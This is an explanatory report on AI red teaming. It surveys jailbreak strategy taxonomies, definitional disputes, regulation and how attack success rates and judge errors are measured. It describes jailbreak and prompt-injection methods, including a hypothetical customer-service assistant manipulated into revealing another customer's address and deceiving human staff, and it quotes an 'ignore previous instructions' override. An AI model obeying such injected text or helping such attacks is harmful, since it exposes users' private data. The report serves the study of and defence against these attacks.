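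The metaphors suggest different ideas of the task. Breaking into a fortress either succeeds or fails, but moving an object or bending a material can succeed partly. One participant first described an ethics layer on top of the model, then corrected himself and said that the developers had baked it in. "Baked in" describes safety training better, because the training changes the model itself. A separate filter that checks the model's replies is more like a wall. Someone who pictures a wall will look for a way around it, while someone who thinks the restriction is baked in may expect it to be mixed unevenly through everything the model does.

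### Twelve strategies

Inie and colleagues turned the methods that people described or demonstrated into a taxonomy of 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They worked from 190 interview passages about strategy and 134 about tools. The strategies fall into five categories:

- Language: the attacker changes the form of a request, for instance by using computer code or a different tone, or passes the request off as an instruction from the developer.
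- Rhetoric: the attacker persuades or manipulates the model as one might a person, or asks apparently innocent questions that bring out its biases.
- Possible worlds: the attacker describes an imaginary world or machine where the usual restrictions don't apply.
- Fictionalizing: the attacker borrows a familiar genre, takes over a story that is already under way, or assigns roles.
- Stratagems: the attacker exploits how the software behaves, for instance by generating the reply again until it changes, or asks the model itself for help with the attack.

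The participants named most of the techniques, while the researchers named the strategies and categories. The total of 35 includes one technique twice because it appears under two strategies. The researchers do not claim to have found every technique, and they expected many of those they found to stop working. The taxonomy does not show which techniques people used most or which worked best, but it does show that many required little computing knowledge. People learn to persuade, tell stories and play roles by talking to each other, which helps explain how artists and game designers could take part.

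One participant disliked how some people reported the results of repeatedly generating replies. If they got toxic output 12 times in 100, they would say the model was "12% toxic". He was complaining that they had gone from exploring the model to measuring it. Someone exploring a model repeats a prompt to find out whether a failure can happen, and one toxic reply is enough to show that it can. What the percentage means depends on which prompt the person chose to repeat.

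### Search and detection

A percentage of this kind mattered much more to the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed. Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search problem, in which the task is to find successful attacks among all the texts that somebody could send to a model. One called this "a giant space" that nobody could explore completely. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a prompt of only 20 words has 10,000 to the power of 20, or 10 to the power of 80, possible versions. Nearly all of these are nonsense, but even the sensible ones are too many to try, so the tester needs a strategy for deciding where to look.

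People who see the task this way judge a strategy mainly by its attack success rate, its coverage and the diversity of the attacks it finds. Coverage is the share of possible requests that the search reaches. Nobody can list every possible request, so practitioners need an indirect measure. One considered his dataset representative because it contained examples from every category in a published list of risks. Diversity is how much the attacks differ from each other. Several participants pointed out that a search can find many prompts that differ by only a few words. Another said that a popular dataset listed more than 100 harmful actions but that most entries repeated the same actions in different words. Efficiency matters too, because testers often pay for every request they send to a commercial model.

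These measures can conflict. Suppose a program finds one trick that works and sends it to the model 1,000 times with small changes in wording. If 900 attempts succeed, the success rate is 90 per cent, although the program has found only one weakness. A program that succeeds 50 times in 1,000 using 50 unrelated tricks has a success rate of 5 per cent, but the developer learns far more from it. Participants therefore did not want to rely on the success rate alone.

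Alvarado Garcia and colleagues connect the search view with practitioners' training in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually favors those that earn a numerical reward. Such a program has to balance trying new actions against repeating what already works, as does an automated attacker that is rewarded for each successful jailbreak. The two participants quoted at greatest length on the search view named reinforcement learning as their field.

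The other two of the 22 treated red teaming as detecting bad content. One described using a language model to make another contradict itself in conversation. The second studied people trying to get a social chatbot to produce hate speech and discussing in an online forum how to "tame" it. In this view, researchers decide beforehand what counts as bad, people label examples, and a good method finds the bad ones without too many false alarms.

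The usual score for such a method is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are bad, and recall is the share of bad replies that the method flags. Suppose 20 of 100 replies contain hate speech, and a detector flags 25 replies, 15 of which contain it. Its precision is 15 out of 25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which here is about 0.67. Low precision or low recall lowers F1, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing.

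The attack success rate measures how often an attack makes the model under test misbehave, while F1 measures how closely a detector agrees with human labels. A detector could therefore score an F1 of 1.0 on a model that behaves terribly, as long as it classifies every reply correctly.

The participant table gives little support for Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' explanation that people got the search view from training in reinforcement learning. Only two of the 20 people with the search view listed reinforcement learning as their expertise, and two more listed machine learning in general. Fourteen of the 22 participants listed language models or natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, and 12 of those 14 took the search view. Some participants may have learned reinforcement learning without listing it.

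The link between the detection view and NLP looks a little stronger. Both people who took that view were among the five who explicitly named NLP, which would happen about 4 per cent of the time if field made no difference. But the other three took the search view, and the researchers knew people's backgrounds when they sorted them into groups. The detection group itself is also doubtful. The participant who studied hate speech placed the work "in between" hate-speech detection and the search for jailbreaks, and the one who studied contradictions described one model attacking another, which sounds much like searching.

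A simpler explanation for the popularity of the search view is that it suits published research. Participants reused datasets partly because earlier papers had used them, which allowed a fair comparison with previous results. A search method with a success rate is easy to compare in this way. The search view also predates these interviews. In the winter of 2022, one of Inie and colleagues' interviewees talked about not getting stuck in "local maxima", a mathematical term he used for fairly good attacks when better ones lay elsewhere.

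Search and detection also depend on each other. A program that searches for attacks needs a detector to identify them, and it inherits that detector's definition of what is bad. One participant with the search view used an existing classifier to pick out offensive replies and acknowledged adopting its definition of toxicity. Practitioners disagree mainly over whether search or detection deserves the research. Most of these practitioners put their effort into search and used existing detectors with little change.

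The choice also affects which kinds of attack people study. Both people who held the detection view were among the three participants who worked with whole conversations. Conversations are harder to search because each reply changes what the attacker can usefully say next, but contradictions and the taming of a chatbot mostly happen over several turns.

### Hackers, examiners and moderators

Ren and colleagues attribute differences in how red teamers define their task to where they work. The two contractors in their study, who tested other companies' systems, saw themselves as substitutes for malicious hackers. One defined the job as simulating hackers to find problems in networks and systems, including security bugs in the parts that users see. An employee of a technology company instead said, "I'm here to test the systems and users". He wanted to evaluate how they reacted and what defences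 they had, and he stressed that he was not there to steal information.

A third definition, shared across several kinds of workplace, emphasizes preventing harmful content. An outside expert in risk management compared red teaming to content moderation, except that red teams work before the model produces anything harmful. A university researcher described red teams as security guards for generative AI. Ren and colleagues report the same emphasis on prevention from two company red teamers. The university researcher said that traditional red teaming needed more knowledge of hardware and physical systems, while the harm in generative AI was more subtle because it lay in the content.

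The contrast between contractors and employees rests on very few people, and it is less clear when they describe what they actually do. The employee who spoke of evaluating reactions also simulated attacks, then analysed the results and suggested improvements. Besides looking for holes in software, one contractor used ChatGPT to produce many versions of false news stories for testing a model, and the other fabricated reports of weather disasters. One contractor's firm recruited particularly aggressive users to join the professionals in attacking a system. Hackers, examiners and moderators may therefore be doing the same work but emphasizing different parts of it when they describe it. Contractors have good reason to emphasize the attack, because that is what clients pay for.

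### The instructions people receive

How people describe red teaming may depend less on their training or employer than on what they were asked to do. The review by Feffer and colleagues shows how much those requests vary. In a 2022 exercise, Anthropic asked people only to "make the AI behave badly". Other organizers named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Some instructions define harm category by category, while others don't define it. Organizers often give human testers a list of prohibited actions, whereas researchers who give the task to an AI system typically assign it a role and a goal, and often tell it that no ethical limits apply.

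Feffer and colleagues then tested whether such differences change the results. They took instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite them for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. They made each version at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making one named poison. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, refined them by the same procedure and sent them to five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

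Attackers succeeded more often with the broadest and the most detailed descriptions of a risk than with the ones in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm. The finding about detail is more secure because the researchers varied detail deliberately, while the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. All the attackers were language models, so human testers might respond differently. Even so, the way somebody defines the task can change how many failures testers find, so it is risky to compare two red-teaming results without reading what the testers were told to do.

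In the table below, the contractors' row is based on two people, the company employee's row on one, and the moderation row on one outside expert and one university researcher.

| Group | Target | Method | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hobbyists, 2022–23 (Inie and colleagues) | The limits that a model's creators have set | Handwritten prompts, often borrowed from other people and improved | Satisfying curiosity, having fun and exposing risks |
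| A company's own red teams (NVIDIA) | A model and the system around it | Testing by skilled people, with support from automated tools | Finding new weaknesses and deciding whether to release a model |
| Dataset researchers with the search view (Alvarado Garcia and colleagues) | The space of possible prompts | A strategy for exploring that space, judged by success rate, coverage and diversity | Finding many different attacks at a reasonable cost |
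| Dataset researchers with the detection view (Alvarado Garcia and colleagues) | Contradictory or hateful replies in conversations | Comparison with labelled examples, scored by measures such as F1 | Identifying bad content accurately |
| Contractors in China (Ren and colleagues) | A client's networks and AI systems | Simulated hacking | Finding security flaws |
| A company employee in China (Ren and colleagues) | A system, its users and its defences | Simulated attacks, followed by analysis of the response | Reporting problems and suggesting improvements |
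| An outside expert and a university researcher in China (Ren and colleagues) | A model's output | Testing in advance, compared to content moderation or guarding | Preventing harmful content |

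## Does testing a chatbot meet the security profession's idea of red teaming?

In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models at DEF CON, in a competition that the White House co-hosted. They tried to get the models to insist on a wrong answer to a maths problem, for example, or to reveal a fake credit card number. The organisers called this red teaming, but the name was contentious. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* that a red team in computer security tries to break into a system or simulate damage to it, as a real attacker would. Some experts think that typing clever prompts into a chatbot is more like stress testing, in which engineers push software to its limits to see how it fails.

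The dispute is about the attacker and the target. On the strict view, a red team must imitate a plausible adversary and attack a system that people use, including its software, data and staff. On the broad view, anyone who deliberately searches for harmful output from a model is red teaming. Most of the hobbyists and researchers in the interview studies count as red teamers by this broader definition.

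### The arguments over the name

The strict view starts from what attackers want. Someone after a company's customer records will use the easiest way in, which may have nothing to do with making the chatbot swear. CSET mentions several attacks that have little to do with offensive replies: copying the model and getting around the developer's controls, planting bad examples in its training data, and extracting private data through a plugin. A company that has only tried to provoke bad replies hasn't tested for these weaknesses, but its customers may hear "red-teamed" and assume that the whole product is secure. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position. It describes a red team as simulating an adversary's attacks to help defenders protect systems in real use, and treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of that work.

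People who use the term broadly can reply that chatbots do a lot of harm without any intruder, for example by encouraging a distressed person to hurt themselves. Developers also have to test a model before they know which products will contain it, so there may be no deployed system to attack. The history of red teaming doesn't clearly support the strict view either. The Defense Science Board counted critics of plans as red teams, and some military teams looked for any feasible attack without imitating a known enemy.

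None of this shows that such tests need to be called "red teaming". A hospital that checks what its chatbot tells distressed patients could call the work safety testing without losing anything. CSET is mainly worried about regulation, because if a law requires red teaming without an agreed definition, a company can choose the easiest version. But even as a critic, CSET would prefer a shared definition that covers safety as well as security.

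A better argument for the broad view is that real attackers type prompts too. Many academic attacks use gradients, which are calculated from the model's internals and show how to change an input to get a chosen output. These attacks take a lot of computing and usually require access that commercial products don't give. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's testers report that simple handwritten attacks often work just as well, and sometimes better. Testing with prompts can therefore realistically imitate an attacker.

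In one of Microsoft's own operations, though, prompts were only part of the attack. The testers first prompted an application in a language with little training data to find out which internal functions it had. They then used a prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The attack depended on what the software could run and what data it could reach, so a test of the model alone would have shown only that the model could be made to write the script.

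### One assistant, tested twice

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service assistant. A language model reads each customer's message, and the software around it can look up orders in a database. When the assistant can't solve a problem, it writes a summary and passes the customer to a human agent.

The first test covers only the model. The testers send it text directly, with no database attached, so they can easily try thousands of prompts. They find that it insults customers who provoke it and is less helpful when a complaint contains spelling mistakes. They also paste in a made-up order record with a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, and the model follows that line. These findings are useful beyond this shop because other products built on the same model may have the same faults.

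The second test covers the system and starts with an attacker, a man with an ordinary customer account who wants to find out where his former partner lives. The testers add a dummy customer to the database and make getting her address their objective. They log in, ask about their own order, and then ask about hers. The model refuses, so they reword the request until it agrees to look up her order.

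If the software lets the assistant read only the logged-in customer's records, the database lookup returns nothing and the attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak. If the assistant can read everyone's records, the address appears on the screen. Two shops could use the same model and get identical results from the first test, even though only one would reveal the address.

The testers then try to get information through the staff. They persuade the assistant to write in its summary that it has confirmed the customer's identity, then ask the human agent to "remind" them of the delivery address. If the agent trusts the summary, the attack succeeds even if the database is well protected. The testers also look up 400 orders in an hour to see whether anyone notices.

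| Flaw | Testing the model | Testing the system |
|---|---|---|
| The model insults customers who provoke it | Reveals it, and can estimate how often it happens | Reveals it if the shop's filters let the insult through |
| The model obeys instructions inside an order record | Reveals the tendency | Also reveals whether a customer can put text there, and what damage follows |
| The assistant can read every customer's record | Cannot reveal it | Reveals it |
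| Human agents trust a false summary | Cannot reveal it | Reveals it if the rules allow testers to deceive staff |
| Nobody notices hundreds of lookups | Cannot reveal it | Reveals it |
| The model explains how to make a poison | Reveals it | May miss it if the shop blocks subjects unrelated to orders |

The last row is a good reason to keep the model test, since the shop's filter may hide a dangerous fault that would matter in another product. A system test is also a poor way to find small differences in how the model treats people, because these only show up over many prompts. The two tests can overlap, since testers can attach a fake database to a model and see what it tries to look up. This would show how the model uses its access, but not how much access the real shop has given it.

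The repairs differ too. The model's developer might train it to resist the rewording, but a patient attacker might find another. The shop can restrict what the assistant can read, so that an attacker could no longer get the address from it, even though the model would be just as easy to persuade.

### What two companies' testers do

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, initially to look for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fooled older kinds of machine learning. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations. The team recommends starting with the harm that a failure could cause and working backwards to the ways an attacker might bring it about. This resembles the second test of the shop, and it sometimes leads to weaknesses that have nothing to do with AI. In a video-processing application, the testers found a flaw that they could not have found by talking to a model.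 An outdated component let an attacker upload a malicious file and potentially reach the service's internal resources.

Of the paper's five case studies, only the video case comfortably fits the strict view. In another, testers got a model to help with illegal activities by writing the request on an image, but their target was the model itself. In a third, they connected a model to speech software to show how a scammer could automate phone fraud. There, the model is the attacker's tool and the victim is a member of the public.

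The other two case studies have no attacker. In one, testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot responded. In the other, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, sending each prompt 50 times and recording the gender of the people it drew. The "actor" in Microsoft's threat model can be an ordinary user. The team argues that it is probably worse for a system to produce harmful content for an innocent user than for someone who worked hard to extract it. This seems right, and it is a problem for the strict view, which would exclude the worse failure from red teaming. The case studies illustrate a range of work, so we can't infer from them how the team divides its time.

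OpenAI uses the word more broadly still. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, call red teaming an "umbrella term" for several methods, manual and automated. They describe the company's work with outside experts, who look for new risks, try to get past safeguards, contribute specialist knowledge and give an independent view. Before OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E, outside testers found that they could get sexual images by asking for things that merely look similar, and the company strengthened its defences. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. Because this happened unintentionally, testers did not have to act as attackers to find it.

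Ahmad and colleagues also explain why a company might test a system before deploying it, comparing four kinds of access. Testing an early model without safeguards can inform its later training, but the model doesn't behave like the one the public will use, so the company might already have removed some of the dangers found this way by the time of release. Tests become more realistic as the company adds some and then most of the safeguards, although even a late version may lack the live product's monitoring and enforcement. Testers can see everything working together only in the released product, but users already have access by then, so a company that waited for this stage would learn about some dangers too late.

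Products also keep changing after a test. Zenko, who wrote the account of Millennium Challenge, told IEEE Spectrum that if the system under test isn't static enough, "then we're just chasing the past". Ahmad and colleagues accept that later versions can make their findings obsolete. System tests have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because the shop can change its database permissions at any time without changing the model.

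### Should red teaming begin before there is anything to attack?

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that testing a finished model comes too late and covers too little. They regard red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should challenge a project's assumptions from the start. A team that only attacks the model will miss failures caused by decisions made before anyone writes code, and by the way the model interacts with its users and the software around it.

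They propose system-level red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the online shop, the team would first ask whether customers need an AI assistant at all. During design, it would ask what the assistant should be able to read, because unnecessary access, such as to every customer's address, is easiest to remove at that stage. Years later, it would ask what happens to the stored conversations when the shop replaces the assistant. Tests of the model continue alongside this work, and each informs the other. For instance, if testers find that the model follows instructions in the text of order records, the team should reconsider which records it reads.

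More broadly, the paper recommends watching systems for gradual changes in behaviour and sharing reports of flaws between companies, since a flaw in one model may also affect others. It also recommends that teams study agents (AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps) as they interact with people and each other, because some failures may appear only in those interactions.

This complaint differs from the security specialists'. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta think cybersecurity has itself narrowed red teaming by treating it as strictly adversarial, and they don't want teams to judge themselves by how cleverly they can break things. Their idea of red teaming is much closer to the UK Ministry of Defence's. A penetration tester could agree that model tests are too narrow and still object that reviewing a plan for deleting old data isn't an attack. The proposal also covers so much of what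 auditors, lawyers and project managers already do that a claim to have red teamed a system could again mean almost anything.

The paper reports no trial of the framework, so readers can't tell whether it finds more problems than ordinary design review. The paper also acknowledges that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, whose behaviour is partly random. The example of the shop's database shows why the argument for looking at the whole system is convincing even without the framework.

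### When red teaming becomes theatre

Michael Feffer, who led the experiment on red-teaming instructions, had earlier examined what organisations were doing when they said they were red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) used public reports and news stories to review six exercises: the tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the DEF CON competition.

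The exercises had little in common. Some organisations tested once, while others used each round to decide what to examine next. One exercise focused on risks to national security, but most had vaguer aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. The attackers were selected experts, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, or other language models. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before the model's release, whereas crowd members typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some people with a time limit kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy, so the more complicated risks may have gone untested.

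The organisations also differed in what they made public. They published examples of harmful behaviour from three of the six exercises, and a full dataset, containing 38,961 attacks, from only one of those. No organisation gave the complete cost. It was often hard to find out whether a developer had fixed the problems, and none of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model. This is only limited evidence that red teaming rarely stops a release, because a company that abandons a model has little reason to publish a report about testing it.

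The researchers also reviewed 104 papers. Of these, 69 dealt with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt with risks that the researchers thought everyone would recognise, such as leaking private information, while 14 covered both and two covered neither. The sorting is debatable, because the researchers classed phishing messages as unacceptable in any situation, but security testers write them with their clients' permission. Still, the imbalance supports the strict side's complaint that published work concentrates on objectionable text and neglects security.

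The review is less persuasive as evidence that researchers disagree about what "red teaming" means. Feffer and colleagues also searched for "jailbreak" and included papers on defences, so some of the variety comes from how they selected papers. The six exercises are better evidence because they found them by looking for reports of red teaming.

Security theatre usually means precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues apply the phrase to the way companies and officials present red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI safety. When a company announces that it has red teamed a model without saying who attacked what, what they found and what the company fixed, it reassures regulators but gives them nothing to check. The researchers do not dismiss the testing itself, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic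 methods seemed to have missed, and they accept that companies may do effective work in private.

They propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after a test, including whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary and who is responsible for fixing any problems found. At a minimum, they want reports to state the resources used, whether the test met its stated goals, what the developer did about the findings and what other evaluations the developer ran. A strict definition of red teaming would not solve this problem by itself. Millennium Challenge had a determined opponent and a whole fleet to attack, and officials still used its scripted ending to claim success.

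### What governments mean by the term

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave the broad view official standing in the United States. It defined red teaming much as the working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* does, as organised testing for weaknesses, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. It added that dedicated teams usually do the work with adversarial methods, and its examples of flaws included discriminatory output and undesirable behaviour as well as misuse. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to set rigorous standards under the order for testing AI systems in this way before their public release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

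The order is no longer in force, but NIST's online glossary still uses part of its definition. The entry, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, repeats the definition's first sentence but leaves out the one about dedicated teams and adversarial methods. The shortened version doesn't require an attacker, so a careful round of ordinary quality testing would meet it. However, a separate report by NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which is much of what a tester needs for a threat model.

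CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, uses another definition. Its *AI Red Teaming* defines the term as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, and treats it as one part of the wider testing that software engineers have done for more than four decades. Read literally, this definition would exclude Microsoft's team when it tests Microsoft's products, as well as many conventional security red teams, which work for the organisations they attack. Independence matters, but a team can be independent without having an outside employer.

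The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to conduct and document "adversarial testing of the model". Systemic risk means, roughly, danger from the most capable models that could spread widely through the products built on them. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

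The European Commission describes the accompanying code of practice as a voluntary way for developers to show compliance. Companies that sign the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), acknowledge that it applies to providers of these models "and not AI systems". In practice, its requirements extend somewhat beyond the model itself. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluators must match the abilities of likely misusers and the setting where people will use the model, for example by giving it tools. This comes close to imitating an adversary. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that the code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the developer has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one or cannot find suitable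 evaluators after a reasonable effort.

The code uses "red teaming" in both senses. CSET lists it with benchmarks and other ways of evaluating a model's risks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a separate requirement for frequent red teaming of the developer's own networks and physical access controls, to check that nobody can steal the model. A developer could do one kind well and very little of the other, so a statement that it has "red teamed" is unclear unless it specifies which. Neither kind would reveal what the online shop's assistant can read in the shop's database, because Article 55 places duties on the model's developer, and the shop only uses the model.

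## How is an attack success rate calculated, and when can two be compared?

Testers who send a model thousands of prompts usually summarise the results as an attack success rate. To calculate it, they first choose goals, such as getting the model to explain how to forge banknotes. They write prompts for each goal, or run a program that writes them, and collect one or more replies to each prompt. A judge marks every reply as a success or a failure, and the testers combine the marks into a percentage.

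There are two main ways to do the last step. The rate per attempt counts individual replies, while the rate per goal treats a goal as achieved if at least one attempt at it succeeded. With n goals and K attempts at each:

- Rate per attempt = successful attempts ÷ (n × K)
- Rate per goal = goals with at least one successful attempt ÷ n

Researchers use "attack success rate" for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose testers try ten goals five times each, and six attempts succeed, all on the same two goals. The rate per attempt is 6 out of 50, or 12 per cent, and the rate per goal is 2 out of 10, or 20 per cent.

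### What the datasets supply

Researchers often take their goals from a published dataset, such as the well-known AdvBench from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). A language model wrote AdvBench's harmful requests, and the attack in the paper adds a string of characters to each one. People who use AdvBench often search replies for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a success. Zou and colleagues also tested whether their attack could make a model reproduce a harmful text word for word. A program can check that without interpretation, but few attackers need a model to repeat something they have already written.

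Some of AdvBench's prompts are repetitive or confused. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 prompts. Another prompt asks for an eco-terrorism plan that would cause significant environmental damage, apparently taking the term to mean attacks on the environment rather than attacks meant to protect it.

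Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, chose their goals more carefully. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote 510 harmful requests themselves, using the summary as a guide. They tried to remove requests that many people might make for good reasons. They also wanted many requests to be hard to satisfy with a search engine, so some come with background documents or an image. In a small trial, one researcher searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several sets, and found them for half of the AdvBench requests but none of the HarmBench requests with background documents.

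For each behaviour in HarmBench, an attack produces a set of prompts. The model answers each prompt once, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, and a classifier judges the reply. The classifier counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success even if the attempt fails. For example, if a prompt asks for a program that secretly records typing, code that doesn't work still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure whether safety training holds, separately from how good the model is at programming. For copyright, however, the reply must contain the protected text.

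Souly and colleagues made the opposite choice for their own benchmark, StrongREJECT. It has 313 requests, all of which leading models refused when asked directly, and all of which a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A language model then decides whether each reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The program rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

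Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, which makes the final score zero for every refusal. If a reply that isn't a refusal is rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, which average to a score of 0.5. Because replies can earn partial scores like this, the average over all requests is not a success rate. Researchers can calculate a success rate by choosing a cut-off for individual scores. If only scores above 0.5 count as successes, this reply is a failure.

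*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took opening questions mostly from earlier red-teaming conversations and had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer them. Paid annotators checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and labelled it unsafe if it posed a risk in any of them. They labelled about 57 per cent of the 30,207 pairs unsafe. That figure describes Alpaca's answers to these questions, so it can't serve as a success rate for another model. The labels are more useful for training or checking a judge, but they are imperfect. In a larger edition of the dataset, where several people usually labelled each pair, annotators agreed on safe or unsafe only about 82 per cent of the time.

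| Dataset | Goals | Replies | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 requests written by a language model | New replies; the number varies between studies | Often a search for phrases of refusal | Share of requests without a refusal |
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours, some with documents or images | One new reply to each prompt | A classifier, or text matching for copyright | Share of prompts that led the model to comply or clearly try to |
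| StrongREJECT | 313 requests that leading models refused | New replies from the model under test | A language model with scoring instructions | Average score from 0 to 1 |
| BeaverTails | Questions mostly from earlier red teaming | Stored replies from Alpaca-7B | Human annotators | Share of question-and-answer pairs labelled unsafe |

### What happens when testers try again

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each attempt at a goal has a 2 per cent chance of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. For K attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A tester could truthfully report either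 2 per cent or 64 per cent as the success rate for the same attack on the same model.

Two models with the same success rate for a single attempt can also have very different rates after repeated attempts. For example, one model might have a 2 per cent chance of failing on each attempt for all 100 goals, while another always fails on two goals and never on the other 98. With one attempt per goal, attacks on both succeed 2 per cent of the time on average. With 50 attempts per goal, if one success is enough, the first model's rate rises to about 64 per cent and the second's stays at 2 per cent.

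Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of a judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, independently each time. With 50 replies per goal, it would report success on about 39.5 per cent of goals even if the model never produced anything harmful.

### What judge errors do to the rate

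A judge's errors can distort a comparison even with a single attempt per prompt. Suppose that one system truly fails on 5 per cent of prompts and another on 10 per cent, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of real failures but wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe replies. In 1,000 replies from the first system, the judge catches 45 of the 50 failures and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe replies, which gives a reported rate of 14 per cent. For the second system, it catches 90 of 100 failures and wrongly flags 90 of 900 safe replies, which gives 18 per cent. The second system fails twice as often as the first, but its reported rate is only about 1.3 times as high. Any judge that wrongly flags many safe replies will make the relative difference between two fairly safe systems look smaller than it is.

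Testers can correct the distortion if they know the judge's error rates. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. For the first system, that is (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.05. If the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates on both systems, the worse system will still have the higher expected reported rate. The ranking becomes unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between the systems.

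Some automated judges greatly overestimate success. Souly and colleagues had five people rate how far the jailbreak had succeeded in each of 1,361 replies, and took the median rating. Compared with these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT scoring instructions each overestimated it by only about 0.01. The researchers attribute much of the overestimate to jailbreaks that make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well. They tested this by applying jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

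Judges can also miss successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human verdicts on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it reported about 17 per cent more successes than people did (0.974 / 0.835 ≈ 1.17). Three general-purpose language models acting as judges had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65, so the worst missed more than nine-tenths of the successes that people saw. Adding one sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply often changed these models' verdicts.

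Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change a ranking of attacks. They tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 AdvBench requests. One attack, which translates a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when the judge searched for refusal phrases. When a language model applied the StrongREJECT instructions instead, the attack succeeded in only 4 of 150 and fell from first place to last. Nobody had checked the second judge against human labels for this experiment, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove it right. But when the researchers read the 50 replies selected from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

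### When two rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), Chouldechova, Cooper and four colleagues at Microsoft ask when a difference between two attack success rates justifies calling one system safer or one attack stronger. Their answer combines statistics with measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure abstract ideas such as democracy.

They imagine a team whose new jailbreak succeeds 65 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an older one. Those numbers describe the attacks the team ran. If the team says the new jailbreak is better, it is also making a claim about attacks it didn't run, and assuming that its way of counting success is the right one. A medical trial raises the same two questions. If 65 per cent of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40 per cent on the old one, doctors need to know whether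 other patients would benefit too, and whether survival is all that matters, since the drug might have terrible side effects.

A statistical test can help with the first step. For example, Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate an average score to within about 0.05, with 90 per cent confidence. But a larger sample does not make two results comparable if they measure different things, such as two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming papers make this kind of comparison quite often.

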